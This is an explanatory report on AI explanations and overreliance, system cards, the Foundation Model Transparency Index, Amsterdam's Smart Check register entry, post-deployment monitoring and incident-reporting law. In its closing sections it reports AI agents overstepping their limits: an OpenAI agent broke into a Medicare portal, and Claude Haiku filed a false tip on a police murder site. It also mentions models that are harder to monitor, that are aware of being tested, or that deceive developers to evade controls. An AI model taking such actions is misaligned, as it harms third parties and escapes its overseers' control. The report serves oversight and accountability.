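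Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was no more reliable in those cases. Even the group that saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations judged 66.9% of the prices correctly, less than the 75% they would have reached by following every recommendation.

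Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from a small study of 35 neurosurgeons. They read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

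### When explanations helped

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. One wrong answer, for example, stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

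Readers can also check an explanation against the evidence, if the evidence is easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 people, who assessed a language model's verdicts on factual claims with the documents behind each verdict on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations made no detectable difference to either figure. However, 83% of those without a written explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one, so some people evidently read the explanation in place of the evidence.

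People's experience with AI also matters. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the advice contradicted a participant's first choice. With text explanations, people who had no experience with AI hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice, switching to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time. People with experience switched to right advice 51.1% of the time and to wrong advice 36.9% of the time. With bar charts, however, the experienced group switched to wrong advice more often (59.0%) than to right advice (53.0%). A company that has tested one kind of explanation on its engineers can't assume the result will hold for its customers or for a different display.

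Some studies report that explanations help overall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians saw both right and wrong recommendations, and explanations improved a combined score for agreeing with the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. That is encouraging, but a combined score can also rise when people accept more errors, as it did with the invoices, so readers need to see the two rates separately.

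### Tests that can't detect overreliance

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. An explanation that made clinicians accept all advice would therefore have got a perfect score.

A supplier may instead offer a survey in which users say that the explanations made them more confident. Such a survey measures trust, but not whether people follow the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. To find out whether a supplier has evidence of more than trust, a buyer can ask how much wrong advice people followed with and without the explanations.

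An ordinary test of a very accurate system contains too few errors to measure reliably how often people follow wrong advice. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, 100 cases will include about two errors. The tester can add more of the system's real past errors, measure how often people follow right and wrong advice, and then use the system's actual error rate to calculate how accurate people's decisions would be at work. This estimate may be too optimistic, because people who see many errors in a test may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

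### Engineering for trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues argue that developers should aim primarily for trustworthiness, because explanations don't reliably produce trust and trust may be misplaced anyway. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a context if it works properly there and she would be justified in believing that it does. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, but a hiring system would have to be fair as well as accurate.

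They give three reasons. First, developers have much more control over how well a system works than over whether people trust it, which also depends on advertising, preconceptions and what friends think. Second, a bad system does harm whether or not people trust it. For example, a racist system for assessing defendants will probably lead to worse decisions than a good system would, even if judges distrust the good one. Third, if a developer persuades people to trust a system, that trust is likely to collapse when the system fails, while a system that works well can earn trust over time.

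Kim and colleagues increased people's reliance just by adding a paragraph of text, which weakens the argument about control but strengthens the moral one. If developers can persuade people to follow advice this easily, they need to first make sure the advice deserves to be followed. The dermatologists are a harder case for Kästner and colleagues, because doctors who ignore 90% of a system's useful corrections benefit little from its quality. An organisation that has built or bought a trustworthy system still has to measure whether its staff use it well.

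Kästner and colleagues also argue that explanations contribute to trustworthiness, because understanding a system can justify a person's belief that it works. They treat this as a claim about what justifies a belief, so experiments on what people actually believe can't refute it. The claim holds only for explanations that contain evidence about performance, and many don't, including the reasons for the invented loan refusal. For most users, a record of independent tests is a better justification. An explanation adds most for a specialist who can use it to work out where the test results will stop applying.

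### Whether anyone can scrutinise a system and trust it

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that an organisation asks its staff to hold incompatible attitudes when it wants them both to scrutinise a system's explanations and to trust the system. An explanation improves a decision only if the person making the decision examines the explanation critically, which requires a deliberative attitude. But trusting the system, on the account of trust the paper adopts, means being disposed to put questions about its reliability out of mind.

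One could reject that account of trust, since many researchers use "trust" to mean appropriate reliance, which requires people to question advice that may be wrong. The paper acknowledges this usage, but its own definition fits how people talk about trusting a colleague or a ladder. It also fits the aims of many organisations, which hope users will stop hesitating when they say they want users to trust AI.

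A person can also hold the two attitudes at different times or about different things. A radiologist might examine a system's explanations closely for a month, then rely on it for routine scans and look at the explanation only when a result surprises her. Atf and Lewis, who accept that there is a dilemma, describe full trust as not constantly doubting the AI, which leaves room for occasional doubt. But the radiologist may stop being surprised. Once she no longer expects errors, she has less reason to look for them, and the explanations may no longer serve their purpose.

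The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that the tension is real but moderate. Participants who trusted the system more used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and followed the advice more (0.43). But they also used the explanations slightly more (0.26), which doesn't fit the claim that trusting people stop attending to explanations. They may have read the explanations for reassurance rather than critically. The correlations don't show whether trust led people to skip the evidence or skipping it gave them less reason to lose trust.

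The paper suggests giving the two tasks to different people. A hospital could have specialists examine the explanations, investigate malfunctions and decide where doctors may use the system, while the doctors rely on it within those limits. Patients would still need explanations to contest decisions. This arrangement is workable, but the hospital could no longer count the doctor who reads the recommendation as a check on the system's errors.

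## Publishing information about a system

If a hospital lets specialists decide where doctors may rely on a system, it has to tell the doctors those limits. It also has to tell patients that it used software in their diagnosis, and a regulator may want the test results. An organisation that publishes a great deal is still not transparent if these people can't find or use the information.

### Choosing the document

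It helps to start with the reader and the decision she has to make, and to choose the document afterwards. Four kinds are common.

| Document | Main reader | What the reader has to decide | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A company building on the model | Whether the model suits the task, and what to test first | The provider, at each new version |
| System card | A buyer or reviewer of the whole product | Whether the product and its safeguards are good enough | The provider, when the model or a safeguard changes |
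| Public register entry | A resident, journalist or council member | Whether to question or oppose the use of the system | The deployer, when use starts, changes or ends |
| Notice | The person dealing with the system | Whether to carry on, ask for a human or contest the result | The deployer, wherever people meet the system |

The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019, according to AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*. *AI System Disclosures*, published by the US government agency NTIA, lists their usual contents: the model's intended uses, its predictable unintended uses, its training and evaluation data, and its performance for different groups and settings. A system card covers an entire system, which often combines several models.

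Users may need information about a system's configuration as well as its underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A laboratory that wants to know whether the assistant will help with its work has to read about the configuration it plans to buy.

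One document can also have many kinds of reader. A 2023 study of the Dutch national Algoritmeregister's users identified nine groups, including citizens and the public bodies that supply the entries. An entry can serve several of these groups if it opens with a few plain sentences on what the system does and whether it is in use, and gives the test results later.

Every document needs an owner who corrects it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and added a dated list of changes two days later. The company had put the wrong model's name on some figures and given the wrong setting for one test result. Most of the corrections were small, but the list let readers who had already relied on the first version see what had changed.

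An organisation may have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of a weakness can help an attacker, case records can expose people, and a description of the method can help a competitor. Often the organisation can leave out the sensitive part and still give readers what they need. A city can publish how often its fraud model is wrong without publishing the score that triggers an investigation. Amsterdam, for example, gave journalists totals instead of individual welfare records. The organisation should state what it has left out, why, and whether an auditor or regulator has seen it.

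### System cards from three developers

The leading developers publish this information in very different forms. Anthropic puts most of it in one document. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a regular reviewer of these documents, reports that the June card is 319 pages long. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words, according to *Model Cards*, Free Systems' comparison of 28 cards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how Google divided its information on Gemini 3 Pro between a model card, a frontier safety report and a supplement on methods. A buyer who opened only Google's model card would have missed part of the safety argument.

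The OpenAI card is most useful on tests and safeguards. It reports the results of OpenAI's alignment tests and discusses how far the model's awareness of being tested limits them. OpenAI also published a shorter summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which includes the unfavourable finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is an improvement, but a buyer also needs to know the number of flags, because half of a high rate may still be too high.

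Developers disclose much less about how they build their models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the June release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, despite the 319 pages. Model cards have similar gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards from 0 to 5 on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including the treatment of the workers involved. The average was 1.77, and social and labour matters scored lowest. In 55% of cases, the card contained nothing on the aspect being scored.

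A card's length is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it. Readers can judge a card better by listing their questions before they read it, then counting how many they can answer from it.

### How the transparency index awards a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions, called indicators, to assess what 13 companies publish about their foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. There are 34 questions about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use, including who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

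The team asked 23 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two team members then independently scored each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then dispute its marks or disclose more, which raised scores by an average of almost 10 points. The final score is the number of indicators met, so naming the supplier of the computing power counts as much as disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks.

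| Company | Score | First report by | Flagship's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Open |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Closed |
| Google | 41 | Company | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Open |
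| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | Closed |

The paper also gives lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) in one place, but its average of 40.69 matches only the scores in the table.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others, probably partly because secretive companies don't volunteer. But a company that takes part can also use its report to publish things the team could never have found, such as an organisation chart. The score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the index. This flaw is less serious because the reports are public, so the effort produces real disclosure.

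### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average had been 58 in 2024, so it fell by about a third in a year, mostly because the index scored different companies. Nine companies appear in both years, and their average fell by only about six points, from roughly 55 to 49. The four newcomers (xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index had averaged over 60.

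The remaining six points are hard to interpret because the questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworded, split or merged old ones to make the rest, often with a stricter standard. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training, so a company that submitted the same text in both years could have lost the point.

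Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 as several changes combined. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model anyone could download to one that nobody outside the company could.

Still, there was some real decline. Wan and colleagues compared what individual companies disclosed on the same subject in each year. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), then stopped giving a figure. Fewer companies were also willing to take part. According to the index's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. These comparisons support the claim that transparency declined, but they don't establish by how much.

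The latest edition listed on the website, from December 2025, covers models that were flagships in May 2025, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3. Their developers have since replaced these models, so a supplier that quotes its score in December 2026 is quoting a result for an older model.

### A high score is not a safety result

IBM earned a point on the index for publishing the results of its risk evaluation. Its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 (higher is better) on seven kinds of harm, such as violence and deception. IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2, because the index rewards publication whatever the result. Many of the other indicators, such as the cost of the model or the water used in training, are unrelated to the model's safety.

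A point in the index doesn't always mean that the information is public. If a company trains its model in a rented data centre and doesn't know how much energy that took, it can earn the point by admitting this and naming the firm that does know. The company Writer scored 100% on usage data, though no company in the index published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. The rule is fair to companies that depend on others, but someone who saw only the score would expect the figures to be public.

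The low scores are also ambiguous. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at the time. The others may not have tested for risks, or may have done so and kept the results private, and a buyer needs to find out which.

There is no one correct score for transparency. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used a set of language models to score the documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of under $3, and ranked xAI among the best at about 80%. The transparency index gave the same company 14 out of 100 in the same month. The two projects counted different things, so a company can cite whichever score is higher. If a supplier offers either score as evidence that its product is safe, a buyer can ask for the test results behind the relevant indicators and ignore the total.

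### What downloadable weights reveal

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Wan and colleagues distinguish this openness from transparency, which they define as public access to information. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 for transparency and the eight with closed ones averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The three best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, and Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

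An outsider who has a model's weights can run it on her own computers, test it as often as she likes and examine its internal activity. This helps her check the system, because the provider can't choose the test cases or replace the model halfway through. But nobody can understand billions of weights by reading them, so she still has to produce an explanation of any output by some other method and then test whether it is faithful.

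She can't tell from the weights what the training data was either. Training adjusts the weights slightly in response to each piece of text, but the final weights contain no record of which texts those were. If the model recites a passage from memory, that is good evidence that the passage was in the data, but if it doesn't, she learns very little.

This also affects trustworthiness. A model trained on the questions in a standard test can get a high score by reproducing memorised answers, so a buyer needs to know how much the training data and the test overlap. None of the 13 companies in the index, including the five with open weights, adequately discloses this overlap.

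Developers could publish much more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. But a public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that developers train many open models partly on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in a standard way. A bank that builds on such a model may inherit faults from another model it has never heard of. The paper also found almost no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, so the bank can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

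If the bank asks about training data, a provider might reply that its model is open. The bank should then ask for a list of the main data sources, or for the code used to collect and filter the data. If the provider can supply neither, it has disclosed the trained model but not the data used to train it.

### Smart Check in the public register

Amsterdam described Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, in the Dutch Algorithm Register. As of June 2026, the entry listed the system as "Out of use", with an end date of September 2023. The city had last edited the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it abandoned the project. Yet the text still described the 2023 pilot in the present tense and said the city would decide afterwards whether the new way of working was better for its residents.

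In the entry, the city claims that the model treats groups "more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer needless investigations. These claims may have been a fair summary of the tests before the pilot. The entry leaves out the city's reason for stopping and the results of the pilot, in which the bias reversed and investigations rose.

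A reader could notice its other gaps without knowing the history. The section on technical design repeats the three claims without describing the design or even naming the type of model. The city mentions "15 data points" but lists only broad categories such as assets, income and housing. It also asserts that the algorithm makes the reasons for a flag "transparent and explainable", but gives no error rate for any group. The English text is an automatic translation, which may explain some odd phrases but is unlikely to explain the missing results.

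The entry does tell residents which records the city used, that an employee checked every flag before an investigation began, and that a different employee made the final decision. It also gives a contact address and a link to the data protection assessment. Someone the city investigated in 2023 could use these to ask questions, but she would start with the impression that the model had been fairer than the caseworkers.

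The city published an account of the pilot on its research platform, so there is no reason to assume it was hiding anything. More likely, someone changed the status field and nobody was responsible for the rest. Adding the number of applications in the pilot, the reason for stopping and a link to that account would fix most of the problem. Rotterdam did part of this for an algorithm that selected people on benefits for re-examination. In the opening summary of Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city states that it has not used the algorithm since the beginning of 2022.

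Anyone checking a register can look for the same signs: a status that conflicts with the text, forecasts whose date has passed, and claims of fairness without numbers. The problem extends beyond one entry, as Bagchi (2025) found in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study of how the ten largest Dutch municipalities follow data protection law when they use algorithms. Their public information on the subject was inadequate.

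### The case against publishing more

More information can leave people less well informed. The reviewer who read the 319-page card says he had to skip parts of it, even though reading such cards is his regular work. Public information can also be practically impossible to find. When the index team compiled its six reports, it had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Few customers will find a disclosure that researchers overlook after weeks of searching.

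Developers can respond by publishing in layers, as OpenAI did, with a short overview for most readers and the full card for specialists. This works only if the overview includes the bad results. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who got a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents behind it, and readers of an overview will probably behave the same way. The full card is still worth publishing, because specialists can't challenge a test without knowing how the developer ran it. The agent's success suggests that software will make long documents easier to use, but the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and an expert had to identify it.

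Published information can also mislead people even if every statement in it was true when written, as with the Smart Check entry. Withholding the entry would have left residents knowing even less. Publishers should instead give the date and the test behind each claim. "In tests on past applications in 2022, the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did" would have remained accurate after the pilot failed, and the wording would have shown readers that the claim wasn't based on real use.

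The most serious objection is that disclosure can help attackers and competitors. Google told the index team that it withheld information because someone who knows where a company gets its training data could plant harmful text there. It also said that figures on computing power, combined with the architecture and a summary of the data, could help others reconstruct a company's methods.

These reasons are plausible, but they don't account for everything companies withhold. An attacker gains little from learning how a company pays the people who write its training data, or how much its test questions overlap with that data. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, even describe how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe that this much detail does little or no harm to security.

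IBM's score of 95 is weaker evidence that every company could publish everything. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. A company with a far more expensive and capable model has more to lose from revealing how it built that model, and the disclosure could do more harm if others copied the dangerous parts.

How a company explains its refusal to disclose information also matters. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it does not disclose the information. Google gave reasons that a regulator could dispute one at a time, for instance by asking whether naming only the five largest data sources would really help anyone poison them. Anthropic gave the same sentence on 27 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Because that answer is the same for every indicator, it gives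 a regulator no specific reason to examine.

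## Monitoring a system in use and reporting harm

A system card or register entry can be accurate when it is published, and the system can still start harming people a month later. The provider may replace the model, customers may begin to use it differently, or a fault may appear that no test had triggered. After publishing a release document, an organisation only has to correct it, but it has to monitor the system's effects for as long as anyone uses the system, and tell the right people when it finds harm.

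Any hospital that used Epic's first sepsis model could have noticed the missed cases before the Michigan researchers did, by comparing each month's alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis.

An organisation asked about monitoring may answer with its model card. The figures in the card usually come from before the release, so they don't show how the system performs in use. To find out whether the organisation monitors the system, a checker can ask how many of last month's cases it re-examined, how many of those were wrong, and what it did about them.

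### Setting up the monitoring

An insurer that uses a language model to assess claims should decide which harms to count before the system goes live, because afterwards it will be tempted to count whatever makes the system look good. The obvious harm is refusing a valid claim, but the insurer might also count leaks of personal data and errors that fall mostly on one group of customers. Complaints are a poor measure of any of these, since a customer who believes a wrong refusal was correct has no reason to complain. The insurer therefore needs staff to reassess a random sample of claims without knowing what the system decided.

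Monitoring also needs a baseline, the rate of each harm before the system started. Amsterdam could tell that its welfare pilot had increased investigations only because it knew how many its caseworkers had started before the pilot. An organisation that doesn't measure the baseline beforehand can recover it later only if it kept good records of the old process.

The log should contain each decision, the information behind it, the version of the model, any change staff made, and the eventual outcome. Without the version, the insurer can't tell whether a rise in errors began with an update. If the system can act on its own, for example by sending emails or filling in forms, the log has to include those actions too. Some outcomes take years to become known, and others never do. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't measure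 wrongful refusals from repayments alone.

Someone must then have the authority to act on the figures. The EU's code of practice for the largest general-purpose models divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). At the insurer, the head of claims might own the risk, a risk team keep the counts, internal auditors check them, and the board oversee all three. The plan should also name the person who can switch the system off outside working hours.

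Finally, the insurer should write down whom it will tell about each kind of harm, and how soon. The list should start with the people affected, who are easy to forget because the law often mentions only an authority. It also needs a working contact for each recipient, which mattered in the Medicare case below.

### How many cases it takes to notice a rise

Suppose 4% of the insurer's decisions are wrong at baseline, and it wants to detect a rise to 6%. In a sample of 100 decisions, it would expect four errors at the old rate and six at the new one. Chance alone often produces a difference of two, so the insurer needs a larger sample.

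Let *p*₀ be the baseline rate, *p*₁ the rate the insurer wants to detect and *n* the number of decisions it checks each month. At the baseline rate, the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(*n* *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)). A common rule is to act when the count is at least two standard deviations above the expected number. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise in a given month, the insurer needs about

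*n* = [(2√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

For a rise from 4% to 6%, this gives about 875 decisions. The table rounds the sample sizes.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Decisions to check each month | Errors expected at 4% | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,300 | 132 | 155 |
| 6% | 900 | 36 | 48 |
| 8% | 240 | 9.6 | 16 |

An insurer that checked only 100 decisions a month would act if it found eight or more errors, and would notice a rise in the error rate to 6% in only one month out of four. It could combine several months' results instead, but errors would accumulate in the meantime. If the system decides 10,000 claims a month, a rise of two percentage points means 200 extra wrong decisions each month. Collecting 900 checked decisions at 300 a month would take three months, during which the system would make 600 extra wrong decisions.

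The threshold will also produce false alarms. With 900 decisions a month, there is about a 3% chance each month of reaching 48 errors even if nothing has changed, or about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. Errors may have risen because the claims have become harder, even though the model is unchanged.

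A random sample can be large enough to monitor customers as a whole but too small to monitor a particular group. If a tenth of the customers don't write in the insurer's main language, a random sample of 900 decisions includes only about 90 from that group, and the group's rate could rise by half without anyone noticing. The insurer can make up for this by checking extra decisions from the group.

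None of this applies to harms so serious that a single case calls for a response, such as a death or the organisation's software breaking into someone else's computer. The organisation doesn't need a significance test before responding to these, but it does need to find them quickly.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

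Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, it must report as soon as it has established that its system is at least reasonably likely to have caused the incident, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

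It is doubtful whether these two articles bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the classification of high-risk systems but not Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert accordingly dates both duties to 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, these duties cover few systems, if any, until the rules that make a system high-risk apply.

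The guidance is also late. The European Commission published a draft on incident reporting in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment, notes that the final version had not appeared. The amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. It also changes who receives some incident reports, so a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

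The second duty is clearer. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Like the documentation duties in Article 53, this one already applies. The Act sets no number of days, but the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The initial report is due within:

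- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses, meaning situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap in its report, so it must meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

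### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

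The triggers are narrow: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

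New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The reporting duty does not take effect until 1 January 2027, when the Act comes into force. The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, so developers should check the current status of both laws.

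| | Who reports | Longest time allowed | Recipient | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of models with systemic risk | 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes |
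| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

All these deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. A company that takes a year to notice an incident still meets a 15-day limit if it then reports within a week, and a company that never looks for incidents has none to report. An organisation's own plan should therefore set time targets for finding incidents as well as for reporting them.

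A company can file every report the four duties require without telling its customers or the people it harmed, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes require it to tell victims. Reporting an incident to an authority does not make it public either. California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

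### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent researching medical spending, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from them who knew what and when.

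| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
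| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been told | 92 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), for example, reports that the prime minister gave that date. The two dates are compatible because it was still 18 June in the United States.

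The three months consisted of three delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it did in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

The second delay is the hardest to defend. A first notice can be brief and incomplete, even if OpenAI needed more time to work out what the agent had done and how serious it was. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches is a useful comparison, whether or not it covers an incident in Australia. If the five days ran from 12 August, a report would have been due on 17 August.

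The third delay shows why the choice of contact matters. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency then investigated it as a possible weakness in its software. OpenAI would probably have alerted the government faster by calling a senior official and saying plainly that one of its agents had already broken in.

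In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access. It offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the same complaint. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

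### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

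Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. It also told them that it would publish a report on 9 October covering this and other cases of unintended behaviour, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The report included a second incident, in which a model submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic did not name.

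Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The site had marked the tip as spam, so investigators probably spent little time on it. Anthropic described the impact of the incidents in its report as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

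The small impact was partly luck, since a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police also had little chance of discovering the truth themselves, because a form filled in by a model looks like one from a member of the public, and only Anthropic had the log showing that a model had filled it in. When only the developer has the evidence, the victim depends on the developer's monitoring.

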